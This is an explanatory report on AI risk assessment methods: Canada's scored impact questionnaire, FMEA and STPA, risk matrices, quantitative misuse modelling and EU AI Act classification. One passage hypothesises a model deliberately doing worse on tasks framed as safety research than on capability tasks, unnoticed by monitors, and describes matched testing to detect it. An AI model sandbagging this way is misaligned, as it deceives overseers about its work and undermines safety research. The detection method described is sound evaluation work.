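The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set fewer requirements for the lowest level, Level I, which required no notice, training or specific approval. Some duties apply at every level, including legal consultation, monitoring of outcomes and a way for clients to challenge decisions.

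### How one point can change the level

Suppose a system has a raw score of 98. If the department earns 61 of 77 mitigation points, or 79.2%, it falls just short of the threshold and the score stays at 98. That is 58% of 169, which puts the system in Level III. If the department earns 62 points, it gets the discount, which lowers the score to 83.3, or 49.3%, and puts the system in Level II.

In version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, a department earned one point for logging each time staff overrode the system. Under the draft requirements, that single point determines whether a human has to make the final decision about each client. It also moves approval from the deputy head, who runs the department, to an assistant deputy minister.

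A department gets the same discount for any mitigation score from 62 to the maximum of 77, and no discount for a lower score. The discount usually leaves the risk level unchanged. If every score above 25%, 50% or 75% of the maximum counts as the next level up, the discount lowers the level only for raw scores of 43 to 49, 85 to 99 and 127 to 149, which are 45 of the 170 possible scores.

A deduction that rose steadily from nothing to 15% as mitigation points increased would remove the jump. The system with a raw score of 98 would end at 51.1% with 61 mitigation points and 51.0% with 62, both in Level III. There would still be boundaries between levels, since duties have to start at some score, but adding one measure could no longer lower a system's score by nearly nine percentage points.

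The discount also applies to the whole raw score, whichever risks the mitigation measures address. Good privacy protection can therefore help lower the risk level of a system whose main danger is wrongly refusing benefits. In version 0.10.0, letting staff override the system earned two points, and logging the overrides earned one. A department could do neither and still get the discount, because it needed only 37 of the 46 available mitigation points.

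### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says that departments should choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient for the risk questions, because a risk that nobody has looked into scores the same as one that somebody has ruled out.

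A department that buys a system may not know whether it draws on several data sources or connects to other IT systems. In version 0.10.0, each of these was worth four points. If the system's true score is 90 out of 169 (53.3%), it belongs in Level III. Without those eight points, it scores 82 (48.5%) and falls into Level II.

The instruction makes some sense because departments first fill in the form at the start of the design phase, when many answers do not exist yet. Assuming the worst each time would push early projects towards Level IV. Departments must complete the form again before launch, when they should know more, but this corrects the first form only if someone has found the missing answers by then.

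Outside reviewers might notice gaps in the answers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they begin by checking the answers against the available evidence to confirm the level. But review is required only from Level II up, so a system rated Level I because its department knew too little about it is exempt from the check most likely to expose the problem.

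The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added a partial remedy. A department can answer "unsure" when asked whether its training data represent its clients and whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination. It can also answer "unknown" about the share of clients the system will cover, and it has to explain each of these answers. It would be better to calculate the score twice, with the lowest and then the highest option for every such answer. The department in the example would then report a range of 48.5% to 53.3%, and readers would see that the system could belong in either level.

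### One published assessment

Canada's employment insurance programme pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, staff may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 of these recalculations a year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada, the department in charge, trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff can then close the claims with no predicted change and focus on the rest.

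Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give this workload model a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and place it at Level I. The department used version 0.10.0 of the tool and published the results on the Open Government Portal in April 2024, so the current 169-point scale does not apply. The 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points. The model's 30 points were 23.8% of that maximum, and two more points would have put it above 25%.

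Questions about data and IT accounted for 18 of the 30 points, including four because the model connects to other IT systems. The effect on claimants' economic interests added one point, although the worst case described on the form is that staff close the claim of someone who is entitled to more money. The department also gave some answers that are hard to reconcile. It said that the system would interface with other IT systems, but also that the information stayed in a closed system with no connections to any other.

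On the form, the department also reports that the model is 90% accurate in identifying claims with no change. Its form for an earlier model gave the probability that a recalculation would change anything as around 10%. If the 90% is overall accuracy and the later claims are similar, the department could be about as accurate by closing every claim without reviewing it. If the 90% means something else, the model may be more useful than that. The form has no question about how the model compares with such a simple alternative.

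The earlier model did much the same job, but only once, to clear a backlog of old claims. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that model, published on the Open Government Portal in June 2023, show a raw score of 27 and Level II, so the model with the lower score received the higher level. The department used version 0.9.1 of the tool. If the boundary between Levels I and II was also 25% in that version, the maximum score must have been below 108 points.

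Both the scale and the answers had changed, although the same analyst completed both forms. For the earlier model, the analyst answered yes when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. For the later model, the answer was no. If it had been yes and still worth three points, the later model would have scored 33, or 26.2%, and landed in Level II. Instead, the later model, which was meant for continuing use, needed neither an outside review nor a public notice, while the earlier, one-off model needed both. Scrutiny may have faded, but no reason for the answer appears on the form.

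Departments sometimes present a risk level as if it were a research finding. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* says that an algorithmic impact assessment of the passport tool "concluded that the tool has little to no impact on Canadians". "Little to no impact" is the name of Level I. A system gets that label when its own department's answers add up to no more than a quarter of the available points, a score that does not measure what happened to applicants.

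### Why most flags can be false

Even a sensitive screening instrument can produce mostly false alarms if few systems are high-risk. In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000 systems, of which 50 are truly high-risk. It asks seven yes-or-no questions about each system and flags any system with a yes. Together the questions catch 95% of the high-risk systems, or 47.5 on average. Each question also gets a mistaken yes for 10% of the other 950 systems, independently of the other questions.

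A system that is not high-risk has a 47.8% chance (0.9⁷) of clearing all seven questions. The questions therefore wrongly flag the other 52.2%, about 496 systems. Reviewers receive about 543 files, and about 9% (47.5 ÷ 543) concern a high-risk system.

The questions can still be a good first stage. They clear about 457 systems, only two or three of which are high-risk. If answering the questions takes ten minutes per system and a review takes four hours, screening takes 167 hours and saves about 1,830 hours of review. An organisation that fears missing a high-risk system much more than doing an unnecessary review should probably accept that.

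The calculation changes if reviews are slow or reviewers are scarce. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* says its questionnaire takes at least 35 minutes to complete, while the government gives one to three months as an example of the time to allow for an outside review. If every flag led to a review of that length, almost 500 harmless projects would wait a month or more. If the organisation could review only 100 flagged files a year and picked them at random, it would reach about nine of the high-risk systems, and nearly 40 others would stay in the queue or go live without a review. Reviewers who find nothing serious in ten files out of eleven may also start to skim.

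A second, more selective stage would help. Suppose a one-hour questionnaire keeps 90% of the high-risk systems in the pile and clears 90% of the others. About 43 high-risk systems and 50 others would remain, which fits within the 100 reviews, and almost half of the remaining systems would now be high-risk. However, the organisation would miss about five more high-risk systems.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 200 of the 1,000 systems were high-risk, 31% of the systems flagged by the same seven questions would be high-risk, even though the questions had not improved. A restaurant chain can therefore learn very little from a success rate measured at a bank with many credit-scoring models.

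Overlap between questions, such as the National AI Centre's two on autonomy and human oversight, reduces the number of false flags. If two of the seven questions in the example always had the same answer, false flags would fall from 496 to about 445. If all seven did, false flags would fall to 95, but the seven questions would give the organisation no more information than one.

### What adding points assumes

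A weighted sum has practical advantages over an any-yes rule. Anyone with the form can recompute the score, and one mistaken answer among 65 seldom changes the risk level unless the score is close to a boundary. Its weaknesses come from the assumptions behind adding the answers together.

One assumption is that a single set of weights suits every system. Connecting to another IT system adds the same number of points whether that system holds office addresses or medical histories. The weights also change over time. Between the 2024 and 2026 versions, the maximum for questions about the algorithm rose from 6 of 126 points to 15 of 169, almost doubling their share. This may well be an improvement, but it means a system can change level without itself changing. The Secretariat could check how much the weights matter by rescoring published assessments with slightly different weights and counting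 how many systems change level. The employment insurance model, which is two points below a boundary, would be among the first to do so.

Adding the points also lets a good answer in one area offset a bad answer in another. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 30.8%, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". A system with every available point outside the impact and decision areas would score 64.5% and reach Level III, even if it barely affected anyone. No real system would have either profile, but these extremes show how much the areas can offset each other.

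In the published forms, "little to no impact" on health and wellbeing is worth one point. If each of the three more serious options is worth one point more than the last, moving from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" adds three points, fewer than the four for connecting to another IT system.

A total cannot show whether a tool poses several moderate risks or one severe risk among many trivial ones, and this matters most where one kind of harm dominates. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists a tool for applications from spouses and common-law partners at Level II. Kaye notes that automated systems in Canadian immigration sometimes influence whether people must separate from their spouses or children. Level II may be right for this tool, depending on what it does and what officers decide themselves. A minimum rule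 would deal with the problem by adding a critical item to the sum, so that any decision with a very high and irreversible impact on someone's rights would start at Level III, whatever the total.

Adding up points also works poorly for risks that make each other worse. An irreversible decision adds the same number of points whether it affects a newsletter subscription or a person's home, although irreversibility matters far more for the home. Formal methods that combine likelihood with severity handle this better, at least in principle.

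Related questions count one fact several times. In the workload assessment, the programme received four points for using personal information, two more for using it in decisions about the same people, and another for the information's security classification. All three scores follow largely from the programme's use of claimants' records to decide their benefits. Each extra question on a theme gives that theme more weight, whether or not anyone intended this.

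The number of people affected makes little difference to the total score. Neither employment insurance form has a scored question about it, so a model that handled 3,000 claims a year could get the same score as one that handled 300,000. The 2025 wording includes a question about the proportion of clients, but that can be 100% for a programme of any size.

An organisation can use the answers without adding them up into a score. AlgorithmWatch's *Using AI responsibly* describes a two-stage tool in which a first checklist establishes whether a system needs a fuller assessment and which questions that assessment should contain. Answering yes to a question about vulnerable users would then lead to more questions about those users, and good data management could not offset that answer. The organisation still has to judge the longer answers itself, and it will find it harder to compare systems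 without a common score.

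## How formal methods identify, estimate and measure risk

A team can complete a scored questionnaire without working out how its system could harm anyone. Safety engineers start by working that out. Researchers who study the ethical risks of AI have taken an interest in two methods that these engineers already use on spacecraft and nuclear plants. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system into parts or steps and look for ways each could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine how people and machines control one another, because a system can do harm even when every part works as intended.

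### FMEA on the refund agent

The steps below follow *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023). Assessors first list the system's functions. For the retailer's refund agent, these are reading a claim, checking it against the order and the refund policy, paying or refusing, and writing to the customer. For each function, they then list failure modes, the ways it could go wrong. A function might not happen at all, happen only partly, go too far or have an unintended result.

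The assessors then give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how likely the cause is. Detection measures how likely the existing controls are to miss the failure, so a 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. The assessors multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, and recommend fixes for the failure modes with the highest numbers first. The scores in this table are invented.

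| Failure mode | Cause | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a valid claim | Misreads informal English | Staff see the case only if the customer complains | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| Tells a customer that staff suspect fraud | Can read staff notes | Filter on outgoing messages | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Pays a small refund twice | Retries after a slow payment | Daily check of accounts | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

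The wrongful refusal would rank first on severity and occurrence alone, with 24 against 18 for each of the others, but its detection score makes the lead much larger. A questionnaire that covered only severity and likelihood would not show how hard this failure is to notice. Staff could fix this at low cost by checking a random sample of refusals every week.

The other two rows show the weakness of the method. Disclosing a suspicion of fraud and overpaying by a few dollars both score 54 (9 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 6 × 3). The scores are ordinal, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. Multiplying them also means that adding a point to a low score raises the result more than adding a point to a high one. Raising the occurrence of the disclosure from 2 to 3 lifts its combined score from 54 to 81, while raising its severity from 9 to 10 lifts it only to 60. In 2019 the American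 and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced multiplication with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight. A retailer could get much of the benefit by reviewing every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its combined score.

Assessors can also get the direction of a scale wrong. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected. Assessors who followed that wording would give the highest scores to the failures that staff catch most easily. The 2023 paper has the scale in the right direction.

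### STPA on the same agent

STPA begins with losses that the people involved want to avoid. Customers could lose money or privacy, and the shop could lose money or its customers' trust. The analysts then name the hazards, such as a valid claim that stays refused because the customer cannot reach a person.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. The manager sets the refund policy, the agent applies it, and a supervisor handles difficult cases. Payment records and complaints go back to the manager. For each instruction or action, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

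| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refers a case to the supervisor | Missing | The agent settles a disputed claim alone |
| Agent refuses a claim | Present when it should not be | A courier marked a lost parcel as delivered |
| Manager changes the policy | Too late | The agent applies the old policy for a week after a product recall |
| Supervisor suspends the agent | Ends too soon | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the fault |

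Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the manager's weekly report shows only the total paid in refunds. If the agent starts refusing valid claims, the total falls, which looks like an improvement to the manager. The agent is following its policy and the report is accurate, so an FMEA of either part might reveal nothing wrong. STPA is more likely to reveal the missing feedback, and leads to a specific requirement that the report include how many refusals a person later overturned.

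STPA doesn't use scores, so it avoids the arithmetic problem, but it produces an unranked list of unsafe actions. The retailer still has to decide which ones to deal with first.

### Six analyses of image generators

In mid-2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed each for about ten minutes. Participants liked the orderly steps of both. Some already did something similar to FMEA. STPA was less familiar, but it appealed to participants because it starts with the people affected.

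They also saw practical obstacles. A large model's functions are hard to list because there are no clear boundaries between them inside the model. Likelihood is also hard to score, and one researcher said that for some concerns "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward engineers for. These were first impressions from people without safety engineering expertise, so they are evidence of how welcome the methods might be, but very little evidence of how well the methods work.

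In their 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues applied the methods to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who built or evaluated such models. They then carried out one FMEA and one STPA at each of three stages.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
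|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |

At the first stage, both methods showed that a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product could fail to understand artists from those groups. The STPA also covered relations between teams and showed, for example, that the people responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. The hazards at this stage were training data with poor image and text pairs, harmful content, or too little diversity. At the later stages, they included unsafe images and videos that spread false information.

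The researchers found all this without detailed knowledge of the model, which is encouraging for deployers, who rarely have such knowledge. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, so all six took 60 to 72 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. But the study had no comparison group, so a few engineers brainstorming for 12 hours might have found just as much. Nobody checked which of the predicted failures later happened, and a method can produce a long list of plausible failures without finding the ones that matter most.

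FMEA and STPA are not suited to deciding whether a system should exist. In the 2022 paper, Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but neither could settle whether that judgement should be automated at all.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The simplest has four cells. For example, likelihood and severity might each run from 0 to 1 and be divided at 0.5.

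| | Loss up to 0.5 | Loss above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood above 0.5** | Medium | High |
| **Likelihood up to 0.5** | Low | Medium |

A risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and a loss of 0.49 is rated Low, while a risk with a likelihood of 0.51 and a loss of 0.10 is rated Medium. Their expected losses (likelihood multiplied by loss) are 0.240 and 0.051, so the risk rated Low has almost five times the expected loss of the risk rated Medium.

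In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of such errors. At a minimum, every High risk should have a larger expected loss than every Low one. The grid above meets this requirement because all High risks are above 0.25 and no Low risk is. The errors come from the Medium cells, which hold expected losses from zero to 0.5. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but cannot remove them. Cox found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, explains in its account of the proof that ranking errors are possible even when likelihood and impact are unrelated.

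Cox says a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood falls as severity rises. For example, if the likelihood and loss of every risk add up to 0.75, each Low risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.125. Each Medium risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is below 0.125. Every Low risk is therefore worse than every Medium one, and tossing a coin would produce a better ranking. Real risks don't follow such an exact pattern, but small mishaps do tend to be more common than disasters.

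*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the first would arguably rate Medium and the second High. But the first spills about 52 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

There are reasonable arguments for using matrices. Cox judges them by expected loss, but an organisation may sensibly worry more about one ruinous event than about many small ones with the same total loss. A matrix can also get people who would never read a spreadsheet to discuss the same risks. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind each rating, rather than abandoning them. However, assessors should keep their numerical estimates if these are good enough to place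 a risk at 0.49.

### Estimating the numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to quantify the harm that advanced AI could add. They modelled the risk in each of nine cyberattack scenarios as the product of four factors: the number of groups carrying out such attacks, the number of attempts each group makes a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they calculated its probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded.

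One scenario is a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI. They calculated 150 attempts a year from how much work a ten-person group could do, 350 from records of past attacks, and 400 from how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the first figure.

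Their working notes also assume about 200 groups of this kind and a success rate of roughly 10%. Multiplying these gives 4,000 successful attacks a year (200 × 200 × 0.1), or between 1,500 and 10,000 across the range for attempts. If each success cost $100,000, an invented figure, the damage would be $400 million a year, or between $150 million and $1 billion. That range reflects uncertainty about the number of attempts, but not about the other three factors.

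To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could complete every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

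The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and it was the only scenario the human experts covered. For the others, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the role of five invented experts, and one human expert checked these for implausible answers.

A computer simulation then combined the estimates by repeatedly choosing an expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. The result is a distribution of possible annual damage that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

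In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. The sizes of the increases are much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as those implied by the simulated experts' estimates. In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses from the average.

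Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They argue that publishing the numbers still helps experts see where they disagree. A critic who thinks 200 attempts is too many can enter 100, which halves the estimated damage, but a "high" rating contains no number to adjust. Readers could mistake the 200 for a count, though it is a compromise between three rough calculations. A report that quoted only the final damage figure would hide this.

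A little evidence suggests that expert review catches bad inputs. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe sending a reviewer 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. That is a good result, but it comes from one person and one set of errors.

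Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, built a similar model to compare AI companies' danger thresholds. They label the inputs for cyberattacks as their own illustrative assumptions. They give no threshold for biological weapons because they judged the evidence insufficient, whereas a questionnaire with a compulsory score would have required them to enter a score anyway.

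### Harms without a unit and events without a record

Dollars measure the harm from ransomware fairly well, but not a customer's humiliation at being accused of fraud or a town's loss of its local newspaper. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a single severity scale whose levels describe physical injury, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and intangible harms to rights, democracy and wellbeing. The scale lets experts compare very different risks, but setting its levels meant deciding which loss of rights is as severe as a given number of injuries, and people with different values would decide differently. Reporting each kind of harm separately avoids this, but leaves the comparison to whoever makes the decision.

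Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for risks that spread through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

The risk of events that have never happened is even harder to estimate. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a limit because they know an aircraft's parts and have long records of how those parts fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current way to model AI risks. It argues that methods from the nuclear industry fit AI poorly because they assume that assessors can list most failures in advance. A general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its errors can look like good work.

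Expert probability estimates do not replace the missing record. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI systems with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Using 70% instead of the median would make an assessor's estimate of expected loss 14 times as large. The AI systems agreed much more closely, at around 10%, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement may be weak evidence of the true risk.

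These methods also take a lot of time from specialists, who are scarce. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the use of STPA is limited by the resources it requires, not by its value. AI tools can do some of the work, but they introduce new hazards. The paper applies STPA to one such tool and finds, for example, that the tool might email a report with known errors, or that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system's description. A retailer that saves 10 hours by using such a tool should spend some of them checking its output.

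### Staged methods

One way to limit the work is to screen systems first and assess in detail only those that need it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, takes this approach in HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA is not legally binding, and both public bodies and companies can use it.

HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) announced the approval of practical resources for this stage in February 2026. Assessors set the scope, analyse risk factors, map the possible effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law, and then triage the system to decide what further assessment it needs. The legal information service DataGuidance notes that this stage includes an initial decision on whether AI is an appropriate solution. FMEA and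 STPA usually start after that decision.

According to the OECD's summary, the later stages are engagement with the people affected, a detailed assessment, and a mitigation plan, with regular reviews as the system or its surroundings change. For the refund agent, the first stage might identify access to a fair hearing as the main concern, because a customer may have no other way to contest a refusal. The retailer would then ask customers who had complained what went wrong, including some who gave up. Their answers could reveal failure modes that no engineer had thought of. The triage is still prone to the same errors as any other screening instrument, and a system wrongly screened out may never get the detailed assessment.

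ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on running and recording an impact assessment for an AI system. It covers when to do one, who should take part, and how to document the system's purpose, its foreseeable misuse, and its benefits and harms. It connects the assessment to the organisation's ordinary risk management but has no formula for a score.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The most useful addition here is the measure function, in which organisations choose metrics for the risks they have mapped, test the system against them, and record which risks they cannot or will not measure. Readers can then see why a result is missing, whereas on many forms a missing result would look the same as a low risk.

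### Measuring what a form can only assert

A form might include the question "Could this model help an untrained person carry out dangerous laboratory work?" A developer might answer yes because the model does well on written biology tests, or no because laboratory work takes practical skill. Both answers are plausible, and the form provides no way to choose between them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. Because chance decided who got the help, differences in talent or motivation between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

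A trial that finds "no significant difference" may still have missed a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices without AI finish the tasks. With two equal groups, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 28% with AI, but would usually miss a rise to 15%. If many people might attempt something dangerous, the smaller rise could matter a great deal. The result also applies only to the models and tasks in the trial, and developers have since released much stronger models. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks for this reason. They consider trials that compare people with and without AI more informative, but expensive and quick to go out of date.

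Measurement can also reveal behaviour that a model does not report. A developer that suspects its model does worse work on some kinds of task could write matched coding tasks and present each one either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. If, hypothetically, the model completed 40% of the safety versions and 60% of the others, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, the stated purpose would be affecting its work.

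A questionnaire respondent could truthfully say that such a model was monitored, even if the monitors missed the behaviour. An average score across all the tasks would hide it too. A matched comparison can reveal it because only the stated purpose of the tasks differs. The developer would still have to look for the cause of the gap.

A retailer can borrow this design for much less money than a laboratory trial. It could send its refund agent 500 invented claims twice, changing only the customer's name or style of English, and count how often the decision changes. It should decide beforehand how large a difference would require fixing the agent. Few published measures help with that decision, since Rismani and colleagues, in their 2025 review, found explicit criteria for interpreting the result in only 26.9% of cases. They also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of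 one component, such as the model, to harm that users experienced. The retailer would therefore also need to contact some of the real customers whose claims the agent refused and find out how many were owed a refund they never received.

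## How laws sort AI systems by risk

Most of the methods described so far are voluntary. Legislators can make some of them compulsory, but they first have to decide which systems the duties cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, this depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. One system can fall under more than one level, because a provider has to work through a series of questions and may answer yes to several of them.

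### The European questions in order

The table applies the questions to a tool that ranks CVs for employers and to the retailer's refund agent, a customer chatbot that can issue refunds.

| Question | CV-ranking tool | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it an AI system within the Act's scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is the practice prohibited (Article 5)? | No | No, unless it manipulates customers in a seriously harmful way |
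| 3. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1) and Annex I)? | No | No |
| 4. Is its intended use on the list (Article 6(2) and Annex III)? | Yes: recruitment | No |
| 5. Does an exemption apply (Article 6(3))? | No, because it profiles applicants | Does not arise |
| 6. Does a transparency duty apply (Article 50)? | Not to ranking alone | Yes: customers must learn that they are dealing with an AI |
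| Result | High-risk | Transparency duty only |

A system's initial classification depends partly on how the provider describes it. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* has a short checklist that starts with whether the software is an AI system and what purpose the provider specifies for it. A spreadsheet that adds up interview marks by a fixed formula is probably not an AI system. The EU AI Act also excludes military and purely personal uses.

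Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work. The emotion recognition ban would probably apply if the CV vendor added a video interview that inferred applicants' emotions. That ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets such exceptions as balancing decisions, in which the intrusion is just as serious but the purpose justifies it.

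The third question concerns products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product's safety law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes credit scoring but not refunds, so the refund agent would stay outside the high-risk class even if, as in the earlier example, it wrongly refused non-native speakers far more often than other customers. Consumer and discrimination law would still apply to the retailer, but the AI Act would not require anyone to check for the disparity.

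### The exemption and its exception

A use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class. The wording, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One of four conditions has to hold. In recruitment they might look like this:

- The system does a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common layout.
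- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter to applicants.
- It looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result properly.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

These exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance at work. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list. A tool that ranks job applicants profiles them, so its vendor cannot claim an exception by arguing that the ranking is only preparation for a recruiter's decision.

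The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, and nobody has to approve that decision beforehand. According to *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems*, the provider must document its assessment before launch, register the system, and give the documents to the authorities if they ask. A provider that misreads the conditions, or chooses not to read them closely, can therefore have its system on the market for some time before anyone objects.

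### One system in two classes

If the CV vendor adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, the system is still high-risk because it is used in recruitment, but it must now also tell applicants that they are talking to an AI. Partly because of this overlap, Gasiola and colleagues count only three risk levels, as legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a distinct level. The Commission's pyramid places limited risk below high risk, which may lead readers to wrongly assume that the transparency duties don't apply to high-risk systems.

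A system can be high-risk by both routes. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the Annex III list and may also be a medical device. If it is, its provider follows the assessment procedure of the medical device rules under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. The two routes now have different starting dates, December 2027 and August 2028. The amended article on dates does not expressly settle which one governs a system covered by both, so the cautious reading is that the earlier date applies.

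A system's purpose can also change after it is sold. If a manager pastes 50 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five, the employer has arguably given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, whoever does this becomes the new provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Most small employers would not know they had taken on these duties.

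### Risk judged in advance and risk assessed for one system

Gasiola and colleagues distinguish between abstract risk assessment, in which legislators assess a type of use, and concrete risk assessment, in which a provider or deployer assesses a particular system. The EU's legislators decided that ranking job applicants is a risky type of use. They did not assess individual products, so good and bad ranking tools are in the same class.

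Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a formal risk assessment for high-risk systems. The provider must identify the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also consider what it learns after launch, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

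The vendor of the CV tool might find that applicants with career breaks rank lower than their experience deserves. It would estimate how often this keeps a qualified person from getting an interview. It would also have to consider employers who never open an application ranked below fiftieth, since that misuse is easy to foresee. Retraining the model might reduce the first problem, while the second may require changing the screen that recruiters see. FMEA and STPA organise this kind of work, although Article 9 prescribes neither.

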